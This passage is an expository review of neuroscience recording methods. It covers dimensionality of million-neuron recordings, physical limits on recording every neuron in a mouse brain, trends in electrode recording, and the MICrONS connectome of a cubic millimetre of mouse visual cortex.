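The shares are rough, since they depend on estimates of how many neurons each brain has.

Large microscopes also require the experimenter to hold the animal's head still. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCAM*, combined four small microscopes into a 49-gram device, which is heavier than a mouse, and hung it from sliding rails so that the mouse could push it around a maze. In one session they recorded 9,491 neurons across the top of the cortex, and 968 of these responded to the direction in which the mouse was heading. This is about a hundredth of the number that light beads microscopy reaches, but the mouse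 can behave more naturally. Its behaviour still changed. Three mice that had to alternate between left and right turns chose correctly 92% of the time when attached to the device and 47% when free.

### Whether the dimensionality keeps growing

A million neurons could produce a million independent patterns of activity. But if their activity mostly rises and falls together, a few patterns would be enough to describe it, and the brain would be much easier to understand than its size suggests. Many earlier recordings supported this possibility, because a few patterns accounted for most of the activity that researchers could relate to behaviour.

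In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) used light beads microscopy to measure how the number of dimensions, or patterns, in neural activity changes as the number of recorded neurons grows to a million. The mice were free to run on a treadmill or groom while cameras filmed them. About half of the variance in neural activity (how much it fluctuates) lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. But the number of reliable dimensions kept rising with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off.

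To count dimensions in this way, one has to separate real patterns from noise, because any noisy recording of a million neurons has a huge number of dimensions in a trivial sense. Manley and colleagues mainly used shared variance component analysis. The method divides the neurons into two groups and the recording into two sets of time points. On the first set, it looks for a weighted sum of the activities in one group, a, and a weighted sum in the other, b, that rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then computes the same two sums on the second set:

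reliability = covariance of a and b / average of their variances

If the match between a and b came from a real pattern shared by both groups, it will reappear in the new data and the reliability will be above zero, but a match that came from noise will disappear. The procedure repeats this test for each successive pattern until the remaining patterns do no better than chance. It cannot detect a pattern confined to one group, and it may wrongly count an artefact that affects both groups, such as a slight movement of the brain, as a shared pattern.

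Larger samples also make weak patterns easier to detect. Suppose a pattern adds 1 unit to the activity of every neuron, and each neuron has independent noise of 10 units. Averaging 100 neurons reduces the noise to 1 unit, as large as the pattern, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.1. Some of the growth in the count could therefore come from patterns that were present in smaller recordings but too weak to detect.

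In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They recorded zebrafish larvae, some of them hunting, with a light-field microscope at ten volumes a second. Each recording yielded about 2,000 regions, which they treated as neurons although each probably contains several. As they included more regions, the dimensionality rose, then levelled off.

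They measured dimensionality by the *participation ratio*. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, finds the independent patterns in the data and the variance λ that each one accounts for. The participation ratio is then

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k patterns have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals k. Because D squares the variances, it depends mostly on the large patterns, and each small one has little effect. For example, suppose one pattern accounts for half of the variance and n others share the other half equally. With n = 10, D is about 3.6. With n = 1,000, it is just under 4, and it stays below 4 however large n gets. A count of reliable dimensions would give 11 in the first case and 1,001 in the second.

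Wang and colleagues also worked out where the ceiling lies. For a very large random sample of neurons,

D → (average variance of a neuron)² / (average squared covariance between two neurons)

If every neuron has a variance of 1 and the average squared covariance is 0.01, D approaches 100 as the sample grows. It is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and almost exactly 100 for a million. D stays bounded as long as the neurons' correlations do not shrink towards zero as more neurons are added.

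The difference in method probably explains most of the disagreement. In their reply to reviewers, Wang and colleagues point out that dimensionality also levelled off when Manley and colleagues applied PCA to their own mouse data. A ceiling is also consistent with older work. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) found that dimensionality in rat cortex grew linearly with the number of neurons, but the formula above is also nearly linear for small samples. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* applies the participation ratio to recordings from several brain areas. It finds that this measure grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and notes that other measures might behave differently.

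Which number is more useful depends on whether the small patterns have a function. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions in the mouse recordings were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to what they sensed. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that these dimensions might reflect internal states such as hunger, but says that nobody knows. The evidence from human vision is better. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that responses to natural scenes spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. Patterns that recur across people are unlikely to be noise, even if each accounts for little variance.

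Both measures describe activity as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, so they can give a high count of dimensions even when the activity has a simple description. For example, suppose each of 100 neurons fires only when a mouse is at that neuron's own spot on a circular track. The activity depends on one number, the mouse's position, but a linear method needs dozens of patterns to reproduce it. An article in The Transmitter compares this to a printed page folded into an origami crane. The page is a flat sheet, but it has to be unfolded to be read, and PCA cannot unfold it.

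### Whether a sample is enough

Recording every neuron is unnecessary if a sample reveals the same patterns as the whole brain. The best-known argument that a sample can do this, by the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, starts from the task the animal performs. Suppose a monkey makes one-second reaches in different directions. If its neural activity changes appreciably only over intervals of a tenth of a second and between directions 45 degrees apart, there are about 10 × 8 = 80 distinguishable states. The activity can then have no more than about 80 dimensions, however many neurons the brain has. If each pattern is spread over many neurons, a modest random sample of neurons will reveal all the patterns.

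Hoffmann and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Danionella*. They could predict the activity of every recorded cell about as well from 500 randomly chosen cells as from 500 blocks of tissue, each 100 micrometres wide and averaged into a single signal. Accuracy depended on the number of channels and hardly at all on what each channel measured. This fits the assumption that sampling neurons amounts to viewing the activity from a random angle. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that in the larva, the distribution of variance across patterns in a small random sample resembled that of the whole recording.

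But the best predictions in *Danionella*, which used about 400 dimensions, explained only a little over 30% of the variance in new data. The rest could be noise, or it could be activity particular to a few cells, which a sample would miss. Gao and Ganguli's limit also depends on the task being simple. The mice in the million-neuron recordings had no task, and most of the reliable dimensions of their neural activity were unrelated to any behaviour recorded on camera, so there was no obvious way to estimate the complexity in advance. Very sparse sampling can fail even for a simple system. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that a reconstruction from very few neurons can deviate widely from the true dynamics, even when the observer already knows the equations.

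There is a more serious objection for anyone who wants an explanation. Consider two neurons, A and B:

A(t + 1) = 0.9 × A(t)

B(t + 1) = A(t)

After a brief input, A's activity fades by 10% per step, and B copies A one step later. An observer who records only B sees the same fade and concludes that B sustains its own activity through a connection to itself. The resulting model, B(t + 1) = 0.9 × B(t), predicts every later value of B perfectly, but B has no such connection. If the observer briefly activates B, the model predicts a slow fade, but the real B goes back to copying A at the next step. This test would reveal the error, as would recording A, but passively recording more of B would not.

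Such mistakes also have causes other than missing neurons. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) uses the standard equations for how a single neuron's ion channels produce its spikes, and trains models on the neuron's input current and voltage. A model may recover the hidden state of the channels without learning the rules by which that state changes.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) runs a comparable test on a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit the experimenters know. In that circuit, one population of neurons depends on input from another. A model free to use any connections largely missed this input and attributed the activity to connections within the receiving population. When the experimenters drove the circuit to saturation and let it relax, this model produced oscillations absent from the true circuit. A second model received a table showing which connections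 existed between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the sign and relative size of the connections, and it followed the true circuit closely after the same disturbance.

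## Recording every neuron in a mouse brain: heat, space and data rates

The largest mouse recordings so far sample about a million neurons twice a second. Recording every spike in the whole brain would require sampling 75 times as many neurons, 500 times as often, without overheating the brain or cutting through too much of its tissue. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues asked whether this is physically possible. They estimated the data, heat and added material involved, then checked known recording methods against those estimates.

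### The budget

Recording one bit per millisecond (spike or no spike) from each of the mouse's 75 million neurons would produce 75 gigabits a second, or about 800 terabytes a day. This is a low estimate, because an electrode often picks up several neurons at once, and telling them apart requires the shape of each spike. Sending full waveforms, with 10 bits per sample and 10,000 samples a second for each neuron, would take 7.5 terabits a second.

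On the other hand, most milliseconds contain no spike, so the record should compress well. Marblestone and colleagues estimate the smallest number of bits per second that could describe one neuron's spikes, its entropy H, as

H ≈ f × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Here f is the sampling rate, 1,000 per second, and p is the probability of a spike in any one sample. For a neuron that fires five times a second, p is 0.005 and H is 45 bits a second, about a twentieth of the uncompressed 1,000 bits. If every neuron fired at that rate, recording the whole brain would require 3.4 gigabits a second. At 500 spikes a second, p is 0.5 and compression saves nothing.

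The formula treats each millisecond as independent of the one before, and each neuron as independent of the others. Patterns across neurons could allow much more compression. But in measurements from a blowfly, a single neuron's spikes carried up to 180 bits a second, which suggests that compression would shrink the data only five to ten times. Compression also reduces only the data that has to leave the brain. The recorder still has to check every neuron every millisecond to find the few that fired.

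The heat limit comes from a simple model of blood flow. For each gram of brain,

C × dT/dt = P(recorder) + P(metabolism) − k × ΔT

where C is the heat needed to warm the tissue by one degree, the P's are heating power, ΔT is how much warmer the tissue is than the blood, and k is how fast blood carries heat away. With the values that Marblestone and colleagues use, k is about 38 milliwatts per degree. An extra 2 °C, which brain tissue can tolerate for hours without severe damage, therefore corresponds to an extra 76 milliwatts per gram, or 38 for the whole brain, which weighs half a gram. They round this to 40 milliwatts. The brain itself runs on about 15.

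As for space, they assume that a recorder may displace at most 1% of the brain's volume, or 4.2 cubic millimetres.

They describe all these assumptions as first approximations. The 1% limit on displaced brain volume is a guess. The implants they cite as harmless displaced less than 0.1% of the brain in rats and less than 0.01% in monkeys, and a thin sheet that cut long-range connections would do damage however little volume it displaced. The heat model ignores cooling through the brain's surface, so the true limit is probably higher. The temperature also takes two or three minutes to settle, so a very short experiment could use more power. The density of 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre comes from the cortex. Over the brain's 420 cubic millimetres it gives only 39 million neurons, about half the actual number, because neurons are closer together in other regions.

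### Half a nanowatt per neuron

Dividing 40 milliwatts among 75 million neurons leaves about 0.5 nanowatts for each. At 1,000 samples a second, that is 0.5 picojoules per sample, or per bit if each sample is one bit. The table compares this allowance with Marblestone and colleagues' figures for the energy used by 2013 technology. The last column is calculated from these numbers.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Share of the allowance |
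|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 0.000000003 | less than a hundred-millionth |
| One switching event in a chip | 0.001 | 1/500 |
| Amplifying one neuron's signal for a millisecond, ten neurons per amplifier | 6 | 11 times |
| Handling one bit in a commercial radio tag | 78 | 150 times |
| One two-photon laser pulse | 100 | 190 times |

The theoretical minimum energy for handling the information is too low to be an obstacle, but the recording equipment needs much more. A chip inside the brain first has to amplify a spike of perhaps a tenth of a millivolt, and the amplifier needs a steady current to keep its own noise below the signal. The figure in the table is the minimum for a simple design, and real amplifiers draw six to ten times more. Ordinary electrodes don't release this power inside the brain because their amplifiers sit outside the skull.

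Recording every synapse would be far harder. These figures are also calculated, using the extrapolated count of 400 billion synapses. The recorder could use 0.1 picowatts per synapse. At 1,000 bits a second per synapse, that allows 0.0001 picojoules per bit, a tenth of the energy of a single switching event. The recorder would produce 400 terabits a second. All the recording hardware for each synapse would have to fit in a cube 0.2 micrometres wide.

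This assumes that someone wants to follow the signals passing through each synapse. Synaptic weights change more slowly, and reading each one as a two-byte number once a minute would take about 107 gigabits a second, not much more than recording the spikes would. The obstacle to recording a brain's weights is the lack of a sensor that could read them all in a living brain, rather than the data rate.

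For a human brain with 86 billion neurons, recording one bit per neuron per millisecond would produce 86 terabits a second, or close to an exabyte (a million terabytes) a day. At 45 bits per neuron per second, the rate would be 3.9 terabits a second. One bit per synapse per millisecond would produce 100 to 1,000 petabits a second, depending on which synapse count is right. Heat is a smaller obstacle than these data rates suggest. If the limit per gram is the same as in the mouse, the heat allowance is about 1 nanowatt per neuron, twice the mouse's, because human neurons are further apart. But the total would be nearly 100 watts in a brain that runs on 15, and the model is too simple to be reliable at that scale. Wiring is a bigger problem in the human brain than in the mouse's. The human brain is 14 times as wide and needs wires about 14 times as long, so the wires would have to be less than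 half as thick to stay within 1% of the brain's volume.

### Electrodes and transmitters

An electrode detects a spike as a small voltage in the fluid around the neuron. The voltage shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 28 micrometres of distance. Right beside the electrode it is at most about 100 times the noise, so it sinks into the noise at

28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

Reducing the noise tenfold would extend this only to about 190. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that about 130,000 electrodes would put every neuron in a mouse brain within range of at least one.

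That number is much too low in practice, because each electrode would pick up about 800 neurons and somebody would have to work out which of them fired. This step is called spike sorting. Information theory limits how well it can ever work. An electrode with bandwidth B and a ratio S/N of signal power to noise power can carry at most

B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second. For the 400 neurons furthest from the electrode this is about 40,000 bits a second. Reporting which of them fired in each millisecond takes 400,000 bits a second without compression and 20,000 with perfect compression, and real spikes are nothing like a perfectly compressed code. Marblestone and colleagues settle on about 100 neurons per electrode as the likely limit, which means 750,000 electrodes. With the 10 neurons that the software of the time could separate at best, it would take 7.5 million. The wires for those would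 need a radius of about 200 nanometres to stay within the 1%. Factories can make wires that thin, so they doubted that volume alone would rule out electrical recording.

Tiny chips scattered through the brain would remove the need for wires, but they could not send enough data by radio. Radio transmitters can work as separate channels only if they sit roughly a wavelength apart. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, several times the width of a mouse's brain, so all the chips would in effect share one channel. To carry 100 gigabits a second, that channel would need either more than about 100 milliwatts of transmitted power or a bandwidth above a few gigahertz, and tissue absorbs much of the signal at the frequencies that provide that bandwidth. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres, so many ultrasonic transmitters could fit, and infrared light might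 also work. With either method, the chips would exceed the heat limit unless they became 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

### Light, magnetic resonance and molecules

Optical recording needs no wires, but much of a mouse's brain is too deep for light to reach and return in a usable form. In *Navigating neurophotonics, words of wisdom*, the physicist David Kleinfeld puts the limit at about 2 millimetres even for the most penetrating methods, because beyond that depth the beam spreads into a cloud.

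Heat sets a second limit. Two-photon imaging needs at least one laser pulse per neuron per sample. At 0.1 nanojoules a pulse, sampling 75 million neurons 1,000 times a second puts 7.5 watts into the brain, but the limit is 0.04 watts. Sampling twice a second takes only 0.015 watts, which is within the limit. This helps explain why calcium imaging has been able to record a million neurons but not their individual spikes. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review, suggests that several such microscopes side by side could cover most of the mouse's cortex, though still at coarse time resolution.

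Much brighter indicators would reduce the heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb two photons far more readily than proteins do, could lower it to around 100 milliwatts. Neurons that produced their own infrared light would need no laser. The whole brain would emit only about 0.1 milliwatts of light, but each neuron would use roughly a fifth of its normal energy supply to glow, which might well change how it behaves.

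Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) sees the whole brain without opening the skull and produces little heat. Its usual signal, however, is the oxygen level of the blood, which responds over a second or two and blurs over about a millimetre. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds 92,000 neurons. Chemical agents that respond directly to neural activity could remove the dependence on blood, but the scanner would still be reading the hydrogen nuclei in water. These take a tenth of a second or more to recover between measurements, and in that time a water molecule wanders

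√(6 × 2,300 × 0.1) ≈ 37 micrometres

where 2,300 is water's diffusion coefficient in square micrometres per second. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex are about 22 micrometres apart, so their signals would run together.

One proposal is a molecular ticker tape. Biologists would engineer every neuron to copy a known strand of DNA with an enzyme that makes more mistakes when the neuron is active. After the experiment, they would sequence the copies and infer when the neuron was active from the positions of the mistakes. Every neuron would record itself, so depth would not matter, and neither heat nor volume would be a serious problem for recordings of a few minutes. But enzymes copy DNA at irregular speeds, so copies that start together drift apart, and the same position on two strands comes to represent different moments. Averaging over 10,000 copies per neuron would still not give a resolution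 better than 10 milliseconds for more than a few seconds, unless the enzymes were synchronized or ran more regularly than any in nature. In 2013 nobody had demonstrated such a recorder in neurons. Even a perfect one could not show activity in real time, because the DNA is sequenced after the experiment.

### Whether electrodes could reach every cortical neuron

Electrodes can already detect single spikes, so they are the obvious candidate for recording every neuron's spikes. In *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) conclude that engineers should be able to make rigid electrodes that record from essentially every neuron in the neocortex at once. The physical limits they considered were the strength and electrical properties of existing materials, the likely signal-to-noise ratio, the space between brain cells and the heat from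 the electronics.

They propose a grid of microscopically thin diamond needles. Each needle carries many electrodes, with the leads, insulation and an electrical shield in layers beneath them. According to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*, the claim covers all or a significant majority of the neurons in the cortex of rodents and small primates, but not whole brains. Rigid needles would not work in the brainstem and spinal cord of a moving animal, and the flexible electrodes that could replace them need better materials. Partha Mitra, one of the paper's writers, defended the idea by noting that brains already pack a very large number of signal-carrying fibres into a small space. Unlike those fibres, which grew in place, the needles would have to be pushed into the brain.

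Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) base their reply in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* on this step. For one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains 92,000 neurons, they ask how thin the shanks (the parts of a probe that enter the tissue) must be to take up no more than 1% of the volume. Their tolerant scenario assumes the theoretical limit of 100 neurons per electrode, and their strict one assumes three, close to the most that recent experiments achieve.

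| Per cubic millimetre of cortex | Tolerant | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per electrode | 100 | 3 |
| Electrodes needed | 920 | 30,667 |
| Maximum shank diameter, one electrode per shank | 3.7 µm | 0.6 µm |
| Shanks needed, many electrodes per shank | 59 | 608 |
| Maximum diameter of those shanks | 14.7 µm | 4.6 µm |

A shank that is too thin buckles when pushed into the brain. Kaszás and colleagues put the minimum thickness for entering the cortex without support at about 5 micrometres, so both designs with one electrode per shank would buckle. The force a shank can bear grows with the fourth power of its diameter, so a 0.6-micrometre shank would buckle at about 1/4,800 of the force that a 5-micrometre one withstands. A stiffer material such as diamond helps only modestly, because doubling the stiffness allows a shank just 16% thinner.

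Buckling does not rule out needles that carry many electrodes. In the tolerant scenario they could be 14.7 micrometres wide, well above the minimum needed to avoid buckling, and in the strict scenario they would be only slightly too narrow. The closest existing device has shanks of 5 by 10 micrometres, spaced 66 micrometres apart, and recorded 259 neurons. Its shanks widen to 25–40 micrometres above the recording sites to withstand insertion, and the electrodes cover only the last 200 micrometres of each shank.

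The main objection to this design is how the brain reacts to implants. Tissue around an implant becomes inflamed and scarred, and nearby neurons may die. Researchers who implanted sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick and spaced 80 micrometres apart, could later find the tracks by the tissue's reaction, and neurons near the tips looked stretched. Kaszás and colleagues infer that thousands of shanks would cause severe inflammation, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from implants more than 50 micrometres wide. Their inference seems likely to be right, but nobody has tried implanting that many.

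Flexible threads cause far less scarring, but they cannot enter the brain on their own. A stiff wire called a shuttle has to carry each thread in and then withdraw, and it is usually thicker than the thread. To compare such methods, Kaszás and colleagues use what they call the butcher number:

butcher number = neurons destroyed during insertion / neurons recorded at the same time

The number of neurons killed per neuron recorded is a rough measure, because the deaths are estimated from the volume of the wound rather than by counting cells. Recording nearly every neuron would require a value of at most a few hundredths. The arrays that surgeons implant to let patients control computers with their brain signals have values between about 190 and 290. A Neuropixels probe, a silicon shank with hundreds of recording sites that many laboratories use, has a value of about 5. The lowest values in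 the comparison are around 1.5, so every method killed more neurons than it recorded.

The most promising experiment used 64 flexible shanks with 1,024 electrodes in all, and isolated 987 neurons within one cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex. It had more electrodes than the tolerant scenario requires, but each picked up only about one neuron, whereas 100 each would have made the recording complete. The 987 neurons are just over 1% of those in the volume. Many of the others may have been silent, but Kaszás and colleagues estimate that even if 90% were, the system captured only 5 to 10% of the active neurons. Inserting the shanks destroyed at least 4% of the tissue, mostly because of the shuttle wires.

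This result is a bigger problem for the plan than the buckling calculation, since the electrodes should have been dense enough and still missed nearly everything. Kleinfeld and colleagues are still right in the narrow sense that no known law of physics forbids the recording. But their conclusion is about what engineers could build, and the unsolved problem is how to implant it so that the brain still works normally afterwards.

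Kaszás and colleagues call the limits on insertion fundamental for ready-made probes. They would like to see electrodes that form inside the brain instead, such as conducting fibres built in place by chemical reactions, or implanted neurons that grow connections into the cortex and relay its activity to the surface. Mice have tolerated implants of such neurons, but no one has used them to read the activity of particular cortical cells, and Kaszás and colleagues think that understanding the biology well enough to engineer them will probably take decades. Marblestone and colleagues had earlier suggested threading wires through the brain's capillaries, though blocking too many would cause a stroke. They also suggested pulling wires into place instead of pushing them, since a thin wire withstands tension much better than compression.

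### Growth in recordings and what it predicts

Marblestone and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of neurons experimenters can record at once with wired electrodes has doubled every seven years since the 1950s. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, returns to this trend and describes how Neuropixels probes made large recordings possible.

The trend of doubling every seven years seems to have held. Electrode arrays recorded about 250 neurons in 2013, so the trend predicts about 800 by 2025. The largest yield in a comparison that Kaszás and colleagues published in 2025 is an average of 1,401 neurons, from 3,072 recording sites. Experimenters can also insert several probes in the same animal, so the figure for 2026 is probably in the thousands. In *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology*, a chip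 detected spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once, but the tissue was a piece of mouse retina lying flat on the chip, so nothing had to be inserted. The number of neurons was also smaller than the number of electrodes, because each neuron appeared on several of them.

If the trend continues at one doubling every seven years, it would go from 1,401 neurons to the mouse's 75 million in about 16 doublings, or 110 years, and to the human brain's 86 billion in about 180 years. Starting from the million neurons that microscopes already record in the mouse, it would reach the whole mouse brain in 44 years. A doubling time of five years would cut the 110-year estimate to 79. The forecast is not much use because it changes by decades depending on which recordings are counted.

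The count also leaves out sampling speed, so multiplying neurons by samples per second gives a fairer comparison. An electrode recording of 1,401 neurons at 1,000 samples per second yields 1.4 million neuron samples per second. The million-neuron recording, at two samples per second, yields 2 million, which is less than 50% more from about 700 times as many neurons. The voltage recording of 25,000 zebrafish neurons yields 5 million, but it depends on a transparent animal. The target for the mouse is 75 billion samples per second.

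A higher neuron count also does not mean that a recording is closer to complete. A Neuropixels shank passes through several brain regions and records a few neurons from each, so ten probes record ten times as many neurons but still miss nearly all the neighbours of each one. The count can keep doubling for a long time without anyone recording every neuron in even one cubic millimetre.

Computer chips show how such a trend can end. For decades, the energy a chip used per operation fell exponentially as its parts shrank. Marblestone and colleagues point out that the operating voltage then stopped falling at about 1 volt, around 2005, because lowering it further made the transistors leak too much current, and the gains in efficiency slowed. No one could have predicted the timing from the earlier data alone. The minimum thickness of a shank could similarly slow growth in the number of neurons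 recorded, at least for probes pushed into the brain.

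## A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex: mapping connections in preserved tissue

The limits on heat and probe width apply only to a living brain. Researchers who want to map its wiring rather than record its activity can preserve it after death and take years to image it. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the main paper of the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) project. They describe their result as a first draft of what he thought impossible.

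### From a brain to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place and stain it so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. A machine then cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The slices have to be this thin because the finest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. These features are too small for an ordinary light microscope, which cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres.

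The electron microscope photographs each slice, and software aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional image. The next step, segmentation, identifies which parts of the image belong to the same cell. An artificial neural network estimates whether neighbouring points lie inside the same cell, and a second program joins the points into pieces and the pieces into neurons. Segmentation produces two kinds of error. A false split cuts a branch off its neuron, so the map loses every connection on that branch. A false merge joins parts of two neurons, which adds connections that don't exist. People correct both by hand in a step called proofreading.

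Because the tissue is preserved, none of these steps has to be as fast as brain activity, and researchers can return to a neuron a month later. But the map shows only a single moment and, as in the worm, very little of the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine what a connection does.

### One mouse, recorded and then sliced

MICrONS recorded neural activity and then mapped the wiring in the same mouse. The team operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight and chose one for slicing. Over six days in March 2018, this mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns while a two-photon microscope recorded calcium signals from the region where the primary visual cortex meets three higher visual areas.

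The recordings cover an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons. Bae and colleagues list 14 separate scans of about 84 minutes each, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe the recordings as simultaneous. Each scan contains an average of about 8,000 cell recordings. If two neurons appear only in different scans, researchers can compare their responses to the same film but cannot see whether the neurons were active together.

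The team killed the mouse a week after the last scan, long enough for some synapses to change. Cutting the tissue into 27,972 slices took 12 days. Staff watched the machine in shifts around the clock, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the axons that ran through them. Five electron microscopes then imaged the slices for about six months, producing 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images. The team reconstructed a part that had measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living brain, slightly less than a cubic millimetre and about 0.2% of the whole brain.

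Software found 524 million synapses in it. In a hand-checked sample, 96% of the synapses it reported were real, and it found 89% of those that existed. If these rates hold throughout, the true number is about

524 million × 0.96 / 0.89 ≈ 565 million

or some 600 million per cubic millimetre. That is well below the density of nearly a billion behind the usual extrapolation to 400 billion synapses in a mouse brain. At the lower density, the brain would have about 250 billion.

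Finding a synapse is easier than tracing the neurons on either side of it. The software assigned 99% of the synapses on dendrites to the right cell, but axons are harder to trace because they are thinner and much longer. The longest excitatory axon that the proofreaders completed runs for 18.9 millimetres, many times the width of the block, and makes 2,483 synapses. By September 2024 the map had received more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of its 84,035 separate neurons, or 1.7%, had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still missing branches. All the proofreading took place in the larger of the two sections of the data. The proofread neurons account for some 900,000 connections, less than 0.3% of the synapses in that section.

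Proofreading an axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make about 500 extensions a week. At that rate, the remaining axons would take roughly 330 to 3,300 person-years. Better software should shorten this considerably. One automated tool has already made more than 164,000 of the corrections, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. In MICrONS, proofreading and analysis still took more working hours than any other part of the project.

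To link the activity to the wiring, specialists found the same cells in both sets of images, using blood vessels and the arrangement of cell bodies as landmarks. They matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods together matched 29,620 and agreed with the specialists 89% of the time. After all these steps, only 365 of the 1,412 synapses made by one fully proofread neuron end on neurons with a matched recording, and 359 end on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell.

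### Which neurons connect

Neuroscientists already knew that in one layer of the mouse's primary visual cortex, excitatory neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, a pattern called like-to-like connectivity. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used MICrONS to investigate whether the pattern holds across layers and areas, and at what stage it arises. Axons might grow towards regions full of similar neurons and connect with whatever they meet there, or they might also connect selectively with some of the neurons they meet.

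The team took 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 neurons that receive synapses from them, all with recorded activity. For comparison, it used neurons whose dendrites come within 5 micrometres of one of the axons without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same area that never come that close. Choosiness at close range shows up in the rate

synapses formed / length of dendrite within 5 micrometres of the axon

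In the primary visual cortex, this rate averaged only about one synapse per millimetre. Most places where neurons come close to each other therefore have no synapse, so a map of which neurons touch or nearly touch would be a poor guide to which ones connect.

The mouse had watched too few repeated clips to measure reliably how similar its neurons' responses were, so Ding and colleagues used a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each neuron's response to a video. They showed it 250 new clips and calculated how closely the predicted responses of each pair of neurons matched. In other mice, the twin's estimates of similarity agreed closely with direct measurements. The main results also held when the team used the recorded responses instead.

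Both explanations were partly right. Axons ran near the dendrites of similar neurons more often than expected by chance, and among the neurons they passed, they formed more synapses with the more similar ones. This held within areas and between the primary visual cortex and higher areas in both directions. The twin also separates what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Both kinds of similarity predicted how far an axon and a dendrite would run side by side, but at the level of single synapses, only similarity in what the neurons responded to made a connection more likely.

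These are statistical tendencies, and some are very weak. More similar pairs had larger synapses, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a thousandth (0.032²) of the variation in size. Researchers often use size as a stand-in for strength. The sample of 6,608 connected pairs was large enough to make the relationship statistically convincing, but similarity would be useless for guessing the strength of any particular synapse.

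Neurons that received input from the same axon also resembled one another more than their individual similarity to the sending neuron would predict, so similarity between pairs does not fully explain which neurons connect. Ding and colleagues found the same two patterns in an artificial network of 1,000 units after training it to classify images. Deleting its like-to-like connections reduced its accuracy more than deleting randomly chosen connections of equal strength. This suggests that like-to-like connections are useful, though an experiment on an artificial network cannot show what they do in a mouse.

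The evidence comes from one mouse and covers only excitatory neurons. In the layer that most previous studies had examined, connected neurons preferred lines at similar angles, but unlike in earlier work, so did unconnected neighbours, probably because this patch of cortex favours certain angles. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later compared neurons in the same layer by the images that best excite them. Its 706 connected pairs were more alike than unconnected neighbours. This analysis used the same mouse, so it supports using a richer measure of similarity more than it independently confirms the finding.

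### The cost of a whole brain

The storage needed for a connectome can be calculated from the volume of tissue. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes 10 nanometres wide, which is small enough to resolve synapses. At two bytes per cube, that requires 2 petabytes.

| Tissue | Volume | Storage at 10 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole body | 0.002 to 0.006 mm³ | 4 to 12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly brain | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes |
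| Mouse brain | 420 to 460 mm³ | about 1 exabyte |
| Human brain | about 1.2 million mm³ | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |

A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, or a billion terabytes. The figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues, who also report compression methods that shrink such images by up to 128 times. At best, this would reduce the data for a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes and for a human brain to around 20 exabytes.

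The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 neurons, 104 of which were proofread in the first release. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The first figure is about right and the second is some 80 times too small, since one cubic millimetre is 0.00008% of a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

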